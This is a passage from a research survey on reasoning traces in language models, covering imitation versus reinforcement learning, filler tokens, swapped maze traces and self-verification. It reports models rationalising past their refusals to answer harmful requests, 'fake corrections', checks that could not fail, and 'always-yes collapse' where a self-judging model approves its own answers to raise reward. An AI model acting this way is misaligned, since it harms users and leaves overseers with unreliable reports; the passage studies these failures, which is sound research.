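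| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures give the share of individual steps that were right. Most of the contrast comes from how badly imitation did. On the card task, reinforcement learning improved results by only three or four points. In navigation, the model trained by imitation seems to have collapsed because it kept giving compass directions, having never seen anything else. The conditions were also unequal, since the reinforcement-learning set-up let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program.

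One early reply, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin and Zhang, 2025), attributed imitation's weaker generalization to the training data. Varying the instructions during training was enough for models trained by imitation to handle new ones. Adding chains of thought helped with harder versions of a task, such as five cards instead of four. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks. Other researchers accept that the gap exists and try to narrow it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images, narrows it by filtering the imitation data.

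Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu and colleagues had not used long reasoning traces, so their result is only weak evidence about copying reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths traces from a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, the model's maths scores had improved a lot and its scores in other subjects only a little or not at all, as critics of imitation would expect. With eight passes, scores in several of the other subjects fell at first and then rose above the base model's.

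They also tried removing the thinking from the maths examples, and replacing maths with Countdown:

| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Maths with long traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| The same maths, thinking removed | 82.4% | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Countdown with long traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% |

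Copying Countdown traces improved this model more than copying finished maths solutions, even though Countdown teaches no algebra, geometry or science. Ren and colleagues conclude that procedures such as backtracking and verification carry over to other subjects. The traces may instead lead the model to use habits of long reasoning it had already learned in pretraining. The results for InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, fit either explanation. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 53.7% to 54.5% after Countdown training.

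The Qwen model's answers first became very long and kept exploring unproductive paths, and it scored worst during this stage. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more self-verification. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters never got past the first stage and improved little or not at all. So a model that copies reasoning seems to learn the form of the reasoning first, and a weak model may learn only that.

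Training on the long maths traces also made the models comply with harmful requests more often, and much more often than training on the same maths without the thinking. The 14B model would start with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. Ren and colleagues found such rationalisations in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 6.3% for the base model. They suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, including its own refusals.

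Another objection to the original comparison is that the two methods usually train on very different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on them from 33.8 to 43.8, but used eight generated answers per question, whereas imitation normally uses one. Imitation nearly matched that score when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. Adding some 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total, made the results equal. With the right mixture of sources, imitation did better than reinforcement learning.

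That mixture took 90% of its answers from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Imitation could therefore reproduce the benefits of reinforcement learning once someone had run it, but this doesn't show that imitation could replace it. The general scores also need some caution. After copying one answer per question from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing among ten options would give about 10%. It was probably failing to state its answers in a form the grader could read, so part of what the study calls generalization may be keeping to an answer format.

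Hou and colleagues think that more data helps because it includes more of the rare solution methods. Another language model identified 138 methods in the training answers, and students trained on more answers used the rare ones more often and more successfully. They also prove, for a very simple one-layer model, that imitation neglects rare methods while reinforcement learning learns all correct methods equally well. The result for reinforcement learning doesn't match practice very well, since reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, as it did for Qin and colleagues' direct solver.

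A student model that imitates varied, coherent traces can generalize to new tasks if it is strong enough and trains for long enough, so as of late 2026 the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" no longer holds as a general rule. Ren and colleagues compared imitation with GRPO using the same model, questions and number of updates. Imitation scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, though the two methods used different amounts of computation.

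### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Developers often use imitation and reinforcement learning in turn. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages. The developers first trained V3-Base on thousands of traces written in a conversational, human-like style, and then applied reinforcement learning. Next, they used good answers from the resulting model, together with material such as writing tasks, for a second round of imitation. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

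The developers added the first stage, imitation, mainly to make R1's traces readable, because R1-Zero's were hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The later reinforcement learning also rewarded R1 for the share of its words in the right language, although this slightly lowered performance. R1's traces sound like a person thinking aloud partly because the developers chose examples that did, so their tone is weak evidence of what outcome rewards produce by themselves. R1-Zero's traces are better evidence because it skipped the imitation stage.

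Imitation can also make reinforcement learning possible. Chu and colleagues found that they needed imitation to get the model's answers into a stable format before rewards could improve them. But reinforcement learning does not easily undo the effects of poor imitation training. When Deng and colleagues trained their 7B model on the written-up solutions from the s1 data and then applied RLVR, it averaged 17.4%, compared with 24.5% for RLVR alone.

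## Whether the meaning of the written steps matters

When Li and colleagues trained models on damaged traces, wrong digits did little harm and shuffled steps did a lot. Their experiment was about what a model learns from copying a trace. It is a separate question what a trace does for the model that writes it. Models usually answer more accurately after writing one, and there are three main explanations:

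- **Content.** The steps carry intermediate results. Once the model has written "30 − 25 = 5", it can read the 5 instead of working it out again.
- **Computation.** Every extra token gives the network more processing before it has to answer, and the choice of words hardly matters.
- **Form.** Text that looks like a worked solution makes the model more likely to continue with a correct answer, much as a paragraph of placeholder Latin did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

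Each explanation predicts something different if a researcher tampers with the trace:

| Explanation | A step is wrong | Filler replaces the steps | A paraphrase replaces the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Accuracy falls if the answer depends on that step | The benefit disappears | Little changes |
| Computation | Little changes | Much of the benefit remains | Only a change in length matters |
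| Form | Little changes if the style stays the same | The benefit disappears, unless the model has trained on filler | The effect depends on how familiar the wording is |

All three could be partly right. When the researcher intervenes also matters. Training a model on meaningless traces tests whether it can learn to work without meaningful steps, while altering a trained model's trace tests whether that model relies on what the steps mean.

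### Why extra tokens can help at all

These models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, at the current and earlier positions. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps of computation can build on one another before the model produces the next token, however long the prompt is.

Writing out steps avoids this limit because the model turns the result of its top layer into a token, and that token enters the bottom layer on the next pass. Suppose a puzzle describes a ball under one of five cups and a long list of swaps. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it has only one easy step to do at a time, whereas to answer immediately it would have to work through the whole list within its layers.

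*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes the limits of filler using the complexity class TC⁰, which roughly contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can solve. A transformer that answers immediately can't solve problems outside this class, but one that writes enough steps can. Filler, such as a row of dots, doesn't remove the limit. The dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they carry no information from the top layer back to the bottom. They let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of them.

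The content and computation explanations therefore overlap. Extra tokens lengthen the chain of computation only if they carry results forward. But they could do so in a code that no reader would recognise, so the argument doesn't prove that the steps mean what they appear to mean.

### Filler tokens from 2024 to 2026

Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given groups of digits and must decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. With twelve groups of three digits, the model's accuracy was 100% when dots came before the answer and 66% without them, which is close to guessing.

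The model needed a lot of help to learn to use the dots. Half of its training examples spelled out the sums of pairs, which a network can calculate in parallel. When it trained on dots alone, in a slightly longer version of the puzzle, it scored about 71%, no better than without dots. Worked examples in which each step depended on the previous one didn't teach it to use the dots either. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks, and Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from it.

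Some newer models benefit from filler tokens without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300. Placeholder Latin and repeating the problem worked equally well. Written reasoning raised the score to 90.6%, a gain of about 45 points compared with about 6 from filler. GPT-4.1 hardly gained from filler, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with it.

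*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger gains from filler on some tasks. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The researchers could read intermediate values from the network's internal activity at the filler positions. They also showed that this activity affects the answer by copying it from one problem to another, in a task that involved adding a number to a remembered fact. The first problem's answer then typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might write next, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

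The model organised this computation differently from written reasoning, however. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as in an immediate answer, but spread over more positions, whereas with written steps each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the theory that filler widens a single pass and written steps add more passes. On Greenblatt's maths problems, the extra computation from filler accounts for only a small part of what reasoning adds. Filler doesn't replace practice in reasoning either, since Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder tokens barely changed Llama's performance.

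### Mazes paired with the wrong search

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence against the content explanation in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a search through it and the resulting path.

The search program was A\*, which keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet examined. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken so far to the remaining distance to the goal, ignoring walls, and it always examines the cell with the lowest total next. A cell six steps from the start, and two columns and four rows from the goal, scores 6 + 6 = 12. The trace has a "create" entry when the program adds a cell to the list and a "close" entry when it examines one. Each entry gives the cell's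 coordinates and both numbers.

Because the traces have this rigid format, a second program can replay them and check every step. It rejects a trace that contains a malformed entry, enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent or closes a cell that isn't on the list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal, or whose path differs from the one the model then gives.

The team trained one model on mazes without loops and another on grids with randomly scattered walls. On new mazes of the same kind, the loop-free model solved 79.9%, and 97.7% of its correct paths followed a valid trace. The random-wall model solved 56.2%, and only 81.1% of its correct paths had a valid trace. The team also tested another model on mazes that required longer searches than any in its training. It solved 16.2% of the mazes in the group with the longest searches, and about half of those solutions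 had valid traces.

This test is strict because a single wrong entry invalidates the whole trace, which may be thousands of tokens long. The first model's 97.7% pass rate is therefore good evidence that it could carry out the search on familiar mazes. It was much less reliable on other mazes.

The team then trained new models on swapped traces. Each maze kept its correct path but came with the search record of an unrelated maze. The table shows the share of mazes solved:

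| Training mazes and traces | Loop-free | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, no traces | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

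The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they mostly matched or beat the models trained on correct ones. The large difference for random walls remained when the team repeated the training from different starting weights (86.8% against 64.9%). Swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. The team suggests that models need traces to be consistent rather than correct.

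In one case, further training with GRPO and an outcome reward improved the answers while making the written steps less valid. The random-wall model with correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the loop-free model with correct traces, that share stayed at about 98%. The loop-free model with swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy and still wrote no valid traces.

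The content explanation can't account for the success of swapped traces, because their text contained nothing about the maze being solved. The form explanation could account for it, and so could the computation explanation, since a long trace gives the network many positions at which to work out a path even if its text is irrelevant. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

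### The case against calling it thinking

Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, is one of the researchers behind the maze experiments. His group at Arizona State University draws a broader conclusion from them in a position paper, *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026). Its argument rests on these premises:

- Outcome rewards don't require the steps before the answer to be valid.
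- Where researchers can check the steps, valid steps and right answers often come apart.
- Models trained on irrelevant traces can do as well as models trained on correct ones, so the traces don't help because of their meaning.
- A longer trace doesn't mean that the model is working harder. One maze model often filled its limit of 32,000 tokens on empty grids with no maze to solve, and got 5 of 100 right.
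- Pretraining data contains a lot of human reasoning, which is enough to explain why traces sound human. A person's "aha" may mark a sudden change of mind, but all that changes for the model is that it has one more token to read.
- Human-sounding traces mislead people. In a study by the same group, participants who saw the reasoning were more likely to accept wrong answers.

The group concludes that users should check the answer itself before trusting it, and that researchers should stop treating the written steps as evidence of what happens inside the model.

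This position is narrower than its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the tokens improve accuracy, and that some passages may happen to mean what they appear to mean. They don't object to research on how the tokens help the model internally. Their tentative explanation, which they call prompt augmentation, is a version of the form explanation. For a given task, some additional text may make a correct solution more likely, and training teaches the model to write it. Such text wouldn't have to make sense to people.

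Several of these premises are correct. GRPO gives sound and unsound steps the same credit, and Liu and colleagues showed that its arithmetic can make wrong answers longer for no good reason. Misplaced trust is also a danger however the model works. The point about "aha" is weaker because one more token can change everything the model writes afterwards, though whether it does has to be tested case by case.

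The argument depends most on the premise about irrelevant traces, and most of the detailed evidence for that premise comes from small models trained on formal records.

### Larger models and longer problems

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the search written out in English sentences:

| Training examples | Loop-free | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves |
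|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces and paths | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces and paths | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They take this as preliminary support for their main result, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained model, which solved only 1.3% of the loop-free mazes. But training on paths alone did slightly better, so the irrelevant traces did not help. Correct traces added 21 points on mazes with long corridors, but did worse than no traces on caves. In this model, swapped traces did not work as well as correct ones on the harder loop-free mazes.

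A later study with some of the same researchers found a similar limit. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems that define quantities in terms of one another, such as the manatees in a salt marsh and the organs in a manatee. A program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. The team trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations:

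| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The high score of 81.7% comes mostly from short problems. The model with swapped traces solved almost every problem of up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. On problems longer than those in training, it did little better than answering zero every time, which scores about 15%. We would expect this from the argument about layers, since a network can do a few operations internally but needs the earlier results in writing for a longer chain.

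The steps didn't have to be flawless, though. The team also trained several models on traces with shuffled tokens. The model with the mildest shuffling scored 60.1% on problems of 23 operations, slightly above the model trained on correct traces, although none of its own traces passed the check. With three times as much shuffling, accuracy fell to 27.8%. Even the model trained on correct traces gave invalid steps before 31.6% of its right answers on the hardest problems. Some of these answers will have been lucky, because all the answers lie between 0 and 22. More than half of the invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so even a careful reader could easily miss the errors.

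Kambhampati and colleagues, however, report that pretrained Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned to answer questions did better when trained on incorrect traces than on correct ones. Swapped traces therefore don't hurt performance on every task, and they may do the least harm where the model needs few steps that depend on one another.

### Altering finished traces

If a model relies on its trace, damaging the finished text should affect the answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* on three models with 32 to 671 billion parameters. They altered each model's own traces, then had it complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is". On AIME 2025, shuffling the lines changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Hiding every digit reduced accuracy to zero, while hiding every letter raised it by 4.7 points. On programming tasks, where the model had to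 write a whole program, shuffling the lines lowered scores by between two and ten points.

A finished maths trace usually contains the answer, so this experiment mainly shows what a model needs to extract it. The words may still have helped the model find the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how much a stated answer can distort such tests. Deleting only the final statement of the answer from school maths traces made a three-billion-parameter model nearly 20 times less sensitive to errors near the end of the trace.

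### The same reasoning in more words

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate the effects of content and length. They sampled many answers to the same question from each of 25 models, then paired short traces with traces at least 1.5 times as long that another language model judged to follow the same plan. On MATH-500, the longer traces were 0.5 points less accurate on average in 13 independently trained reasoning models, but 1.9 points more accurate in five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some models without reasoning training gained more from longer traces on the easier GSM8K problems, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

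The content of the additional text mattered more than its length. When the long trace was right and the short one wrong, the R1-distilled models' extra text more often contained checks, such as substituting a result back into the problem. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference in any group of models. This correlation doesn't prove that the checks produced the right answers, but we wouldn't expect it if only computation or only the form of the text mattered.

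In a second experiment, the researchers had language models rewrite traces in two versions, one concise and one wordy. In the wordy version, "14 − 5 = 9" might become a sentence about giving away five of the fourteen toys. They then hid the numbers and asked four models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, for the answer. The models typically scored 1 to 4 points higher with the wordy version, though many of the individual differences could be due to chance. On a coin-flipping task, one model scored 20.6 points lower with it. The gains may come partly from extra content, because a bare equation with its numbers hidden contains almost no information, while the sentence still includes the fact that someone gave toys away.

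In the clearest comparison, six models received a trace based on the correct solution to a GSM8K problem, cut off before the final step. A trace of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over no trace. Padding it with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. A proper explanation about as long as the padded trace led to accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded trace did. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points.

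The content explanation predicts these results, at least for models reading a trace that someone else supplied. The models also followed the content when it was misleading. On yes-or-no questions that require common-sense reasoning, they scored 9 to 34 points lower with a trace containing a wrong step than with no trace.

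## How often self-checking changes an answer

Wang and Reid compared long and short traces and found that the extra text contained checks more often when the answer was right. That doesn't show what the checks did. One way to find out is to locate every answer a model writes in a trace and see whether each one differs from the one before it.

### How to class a re-check

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked the candidate answers in reasoning traces from eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five maths benchmarks. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and recorded the candidates. A line counts as a candidate if it gives what the problem asks for or leaves only a trivial step to it. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of N, "N = 7000456" counts as the answer 456. gpt-oss-120b didn't have to solve the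 problems, because a separate program compared each candidate with the correct answer. Human annotators accepted about 94% of 426 extracted candidates.

The text between one candidate and the next is a re-check, and the two answers determine its type:

| Answer before | Answer after | Type of re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
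| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | None of these |

Suppose the right answer is 15, and a trace gives 12, 12, 15, 15 and 15. Three of its four re-checks are confirmatory, but the one corrective re-check changed the answer from wrong to right. The share of corrective re-checks therefore understates how many traces a correction fixed, and it is better to compare each trace's first answer with its final one.

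### First answers and final answers

Over 90% of the re-checks were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. These are the averages over the five benchmarks for five of the models:

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
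| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Kang and colleagues report that the eight models spent 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first answer and gained 1.4 to 3.5 points from them. (The average token counts in the paper imply a somewhat lower range, about 15% to 41%.)

Thousands of extra tokens raised accuracy by only three points, but most first answers were already right. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 18.8% of the time and its final answer 15.3%, so the extra text removed nearly a fifth of the errors. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, it removed about a seventh.

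Models re-checked most on easy problems. Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and fewer than four on AIME 2025. The team takes this as a sign that checking is badly matched to difficulty. But all eight models gained more from re-checks on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024, where five of them gained less than half a point. Some of this may be an artefact of how answers were extracted. AIME answers are whole numbers, while MATH-500 answers can be longer expressions, so the extractor may sometimes have recorded a half-finished answer as a wrong first attempt.

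Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach a more negative conclusion in *FoE*. They split each trace into a first solution and later ones, and set aside the cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 15.5% of the remaining cases went from right to wrong and only 5.4% from wrong to right. Kang and colleagues saw the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark rise from 67.9% to 70.8%, which can't happen if harmful changes outnumber corrective ones. Perhaps the two teams divided the traces differently, or a wrong later solution doesn't always become the final answer. The finding that most re-checks change nothing is therefore more certain than whether the changes that do occur help or harm overall, and it also fits d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's observation that changes of approach are rare and seldom help.

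### Training on traces with more re-checks

If re-checks rarely correct anything, it is unclear why training on traces full of them helps. To find out, Kang and colleagues collected traces that stated the right answer more than six times. They made six datasets by cutting the traces after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written each trace then completed it with a final answer, so that no example ended abruptly. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most re-checks covered half as many problems as the one with the fewest.

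The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these datasets. With traces from Qwen3-8B, cutting the traces at the sixth answer instead of the first raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens per trace after their first answer. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, later corrections accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points. The team suggests that a trace with many re-checks shows the student model several ways to solve the same problem.

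Training on more corrections didn't make models better at fixing wrong answers either. When the researchers varied the share of training traces that contained a real correction from none to all, the chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first answer. In a 7B model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of re-checks by 0.1 points. In a 32B model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

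### Checks before the first answer

All these figures leave out checking done before the first candidate answer, when the models spent most of their tokens. If a model catches an error early and so gets its first answer right, the figures don't include that correction.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this earlier text by having language models divide 1,260 traces into small steps and label how each step relates to the ones before it, for instance as a deduction, a check or a contradiction. The traces contained an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 checks of whole solutions.

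When a local check ended in an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps had already been right, compared with 84% of their replacements, so corrections cut the error rate from 36% to 16%. The replacements also contributed to a right final answer more often, in 20% of cases compared with 5% for the original steps. These figures don't cover checks that ended without a correction. Many of the errors might have done no harm, since about 80% of all wrong steps in the reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer.

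The tone of a model's remarks about its own work also correlated with correctness. In maths and science traces, steps that a reasoning model commented on favourably were right 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it was unsure about and 45.6% for steps it criticised. This pattern would be unlikely if the remarks were only a verbal habit, though hard problems could cause both doubtful remarks and errors.

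In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), about 85 to 95% of checks on existing results confirmed the earlier result. The paper used GPT-5 to label each step and separate these checks from changes of strategy.

### The value of a check that finds nothing

A check that finds no error can still be worth making, because no one knew beforehand that the step was right. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with a 2% chance of an error that ruins the answer. The solution will be right 0.98²⁰ of the time, or about 67%. If the model checks every step and repairs half the errors, this rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, even though 99% of the checks change nothing. A high share of such checks therefore doesn't show that checking is wasteful. To find out whether it is, researchers have to remove the checks and compare the results.

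Long and colleagues used a small classifier to detect when a model was starting to check a result, then inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Doing this every time shortened traces by 11 to 13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A weaker hint, such as "No need to check", could set off a loop of new attempts to check.

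They then tried to suppress only the needless checks. For each new check, the system looked up the 30 most similar among 10,000 checks from earlier traces, and intervened only if more than 80% of those had found nothing. This shortened traces by about 8 to 9%. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, differences small enough to be due to chance. Whether a check is needed therefore seems partly predictable from the calculation at hand. The paper's headline reduction of up to 20.3% comes from suppressing every check on MATH-500; selective suppression achieved 16.8% there.

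Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the model gave about a quarter more wrong answers. When they let it continue to a third candidate on problems that seemed likely to need it, accuracy fell by 2.9 points instead of 3.8, and the token saving was 24.5%.

### Checks that could not have failed

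A confirming check is useful only if a wrong answer would have failed it. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 7B Qwen2.5 model trained by ordinary RLVR. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. The model answered 222, wrote "Let's verify", and concluded that 222 is a multiple of 30 because it is even and its digits add up to 6, which is divisible by 3. It never tested divisibility by 5, the one condition that 222 fails. A model trained with the paper's own method answered 2220 and checked that the number ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Kang and colleagues' scheme would class both models' checks as confirmatory.

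A model can also appear to correct an error without fixing it. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces to signal an early error. During its first solution, the model fixed the error in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were what the team calls fake corrections, which change the wording but keep the same faulty logic. Another 31.1% left the error alone.

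The leading models of early 2025 showed similar failures outside maths. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions that did not copy published ones. The models explained why their rejected questions had failed, wrote themselves advice and tried again. When a new question also failed, it failed in the same way about 84% of the time, compared with 89% without written advice, so the models' diagnoses did little to prevent the same mistake.

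### Rewarding a check for being right

When the final answer is right, an outcome reward gives a superficial check the same credit as a real one. Several teams have therefore tried to reward the checking itself.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes DASH, a training method that splits each reasoning trace at every candidate answer. DASH gives positive credit to text that leads from one candidate to a right one and negative credit to text that leads to a wrong one, even within the same trace. Confirming the same right answer again gets less credit each time. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised a four-billion-parameter model's average on four maths benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%, although its score on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points.

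*Trust, But Verify* rewards the verdict directly, with a method called RISE. The model solves a problem, then receives its own solution in a new prompt and has to predict the score that the checking program gave it. It earns the full reward only if its prediction matches. The team trained three Qwen2.5 models this way and compared them with models trained only to solve problems. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks:

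| Model size | Problems solved, ordinary RLVR | Problems solved, RISE | Own answers judged correctly, ordinary RLVR | Own answers judged correctly, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

The 1.5B model became much better at judging answers but only slightly better at solving problems. Part of the improvement in judging may come from a greater tendency to call answers wrong. The model solved only 2.9% of its attempts at AIME 2024, so a checker that called every answer wrong would have been right 97.1% of the time, compared with 85.0% for RISE. On MATH-500, however, the model solved 54.6% and judged 75.9% correctly. Giving every answer the same verdict would have been right at most 54.6% of the time, so the model had learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones.

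Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied the idea to a much larger model that writes mathematical proofs. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The team then set the reward to 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the model's self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and identifies the real flaws, but nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A second verifier checks that those flaws exist, because a model could otherwise give the right score and invent the reasons.

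With many rounds of checking and revision, the finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. The experiment doesn't show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed, but it does show that checks can guide revision when training rewards their accuracy.

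### When the checker says yes to everything

Both methods compare the model's verdict with a score obtained separately. Without such a comparison, training can lower a model's performance. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. The same model judged whether each answer met each requirement, and the share of "yes" verdicts determined the reward. After 400 steps, the model's score on a test with exact, rule-based marking had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%.

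The team calls this failure always-yes collapse. The same parameters write and judge the answers, so the model can raise its reward either by writing better answers or by approving more of them, and training doesn't favor the first over the second. The model is also likely to miss the same errors when judging an answer as when writing it.

Correctly labelled examples, repeated votes and a penalty for approving failed answers kept the training stable. With all three, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Training with a separate, stronger judge reached 84 to 85%, though over 500 steps.

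Always-yes collapse is a clear case of a checking phrase losing its function. At first, a "yes" depends at least partly on whether the answer meets the requirement. But training rewards every "yes", so the word becomes more likely in all cases, until the model gives it at every check, whether the answer is good or bad.

Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward approval in this way, but it doesn't reward accurate verdicts either, and a similar drift may have occurred in the RISE comparison. Ordinary RLVR raised the 7B model's success rate on AIME 2024 from 2.1% to 12.1%, while the share of its own answers that it judged accurately fell from 45.9% to 21.7%. One would expect this drop if the model had come to approve most of its answers.

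## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning ends

Kang and colleagues could track only the answers a model wrote down. A model may favour an answer long before writing it, and continue reasoning as if the question were still open. Answer commitment is the point in a trace after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. If commitment comes early, a later "let me check" is unlikely to change the answer.

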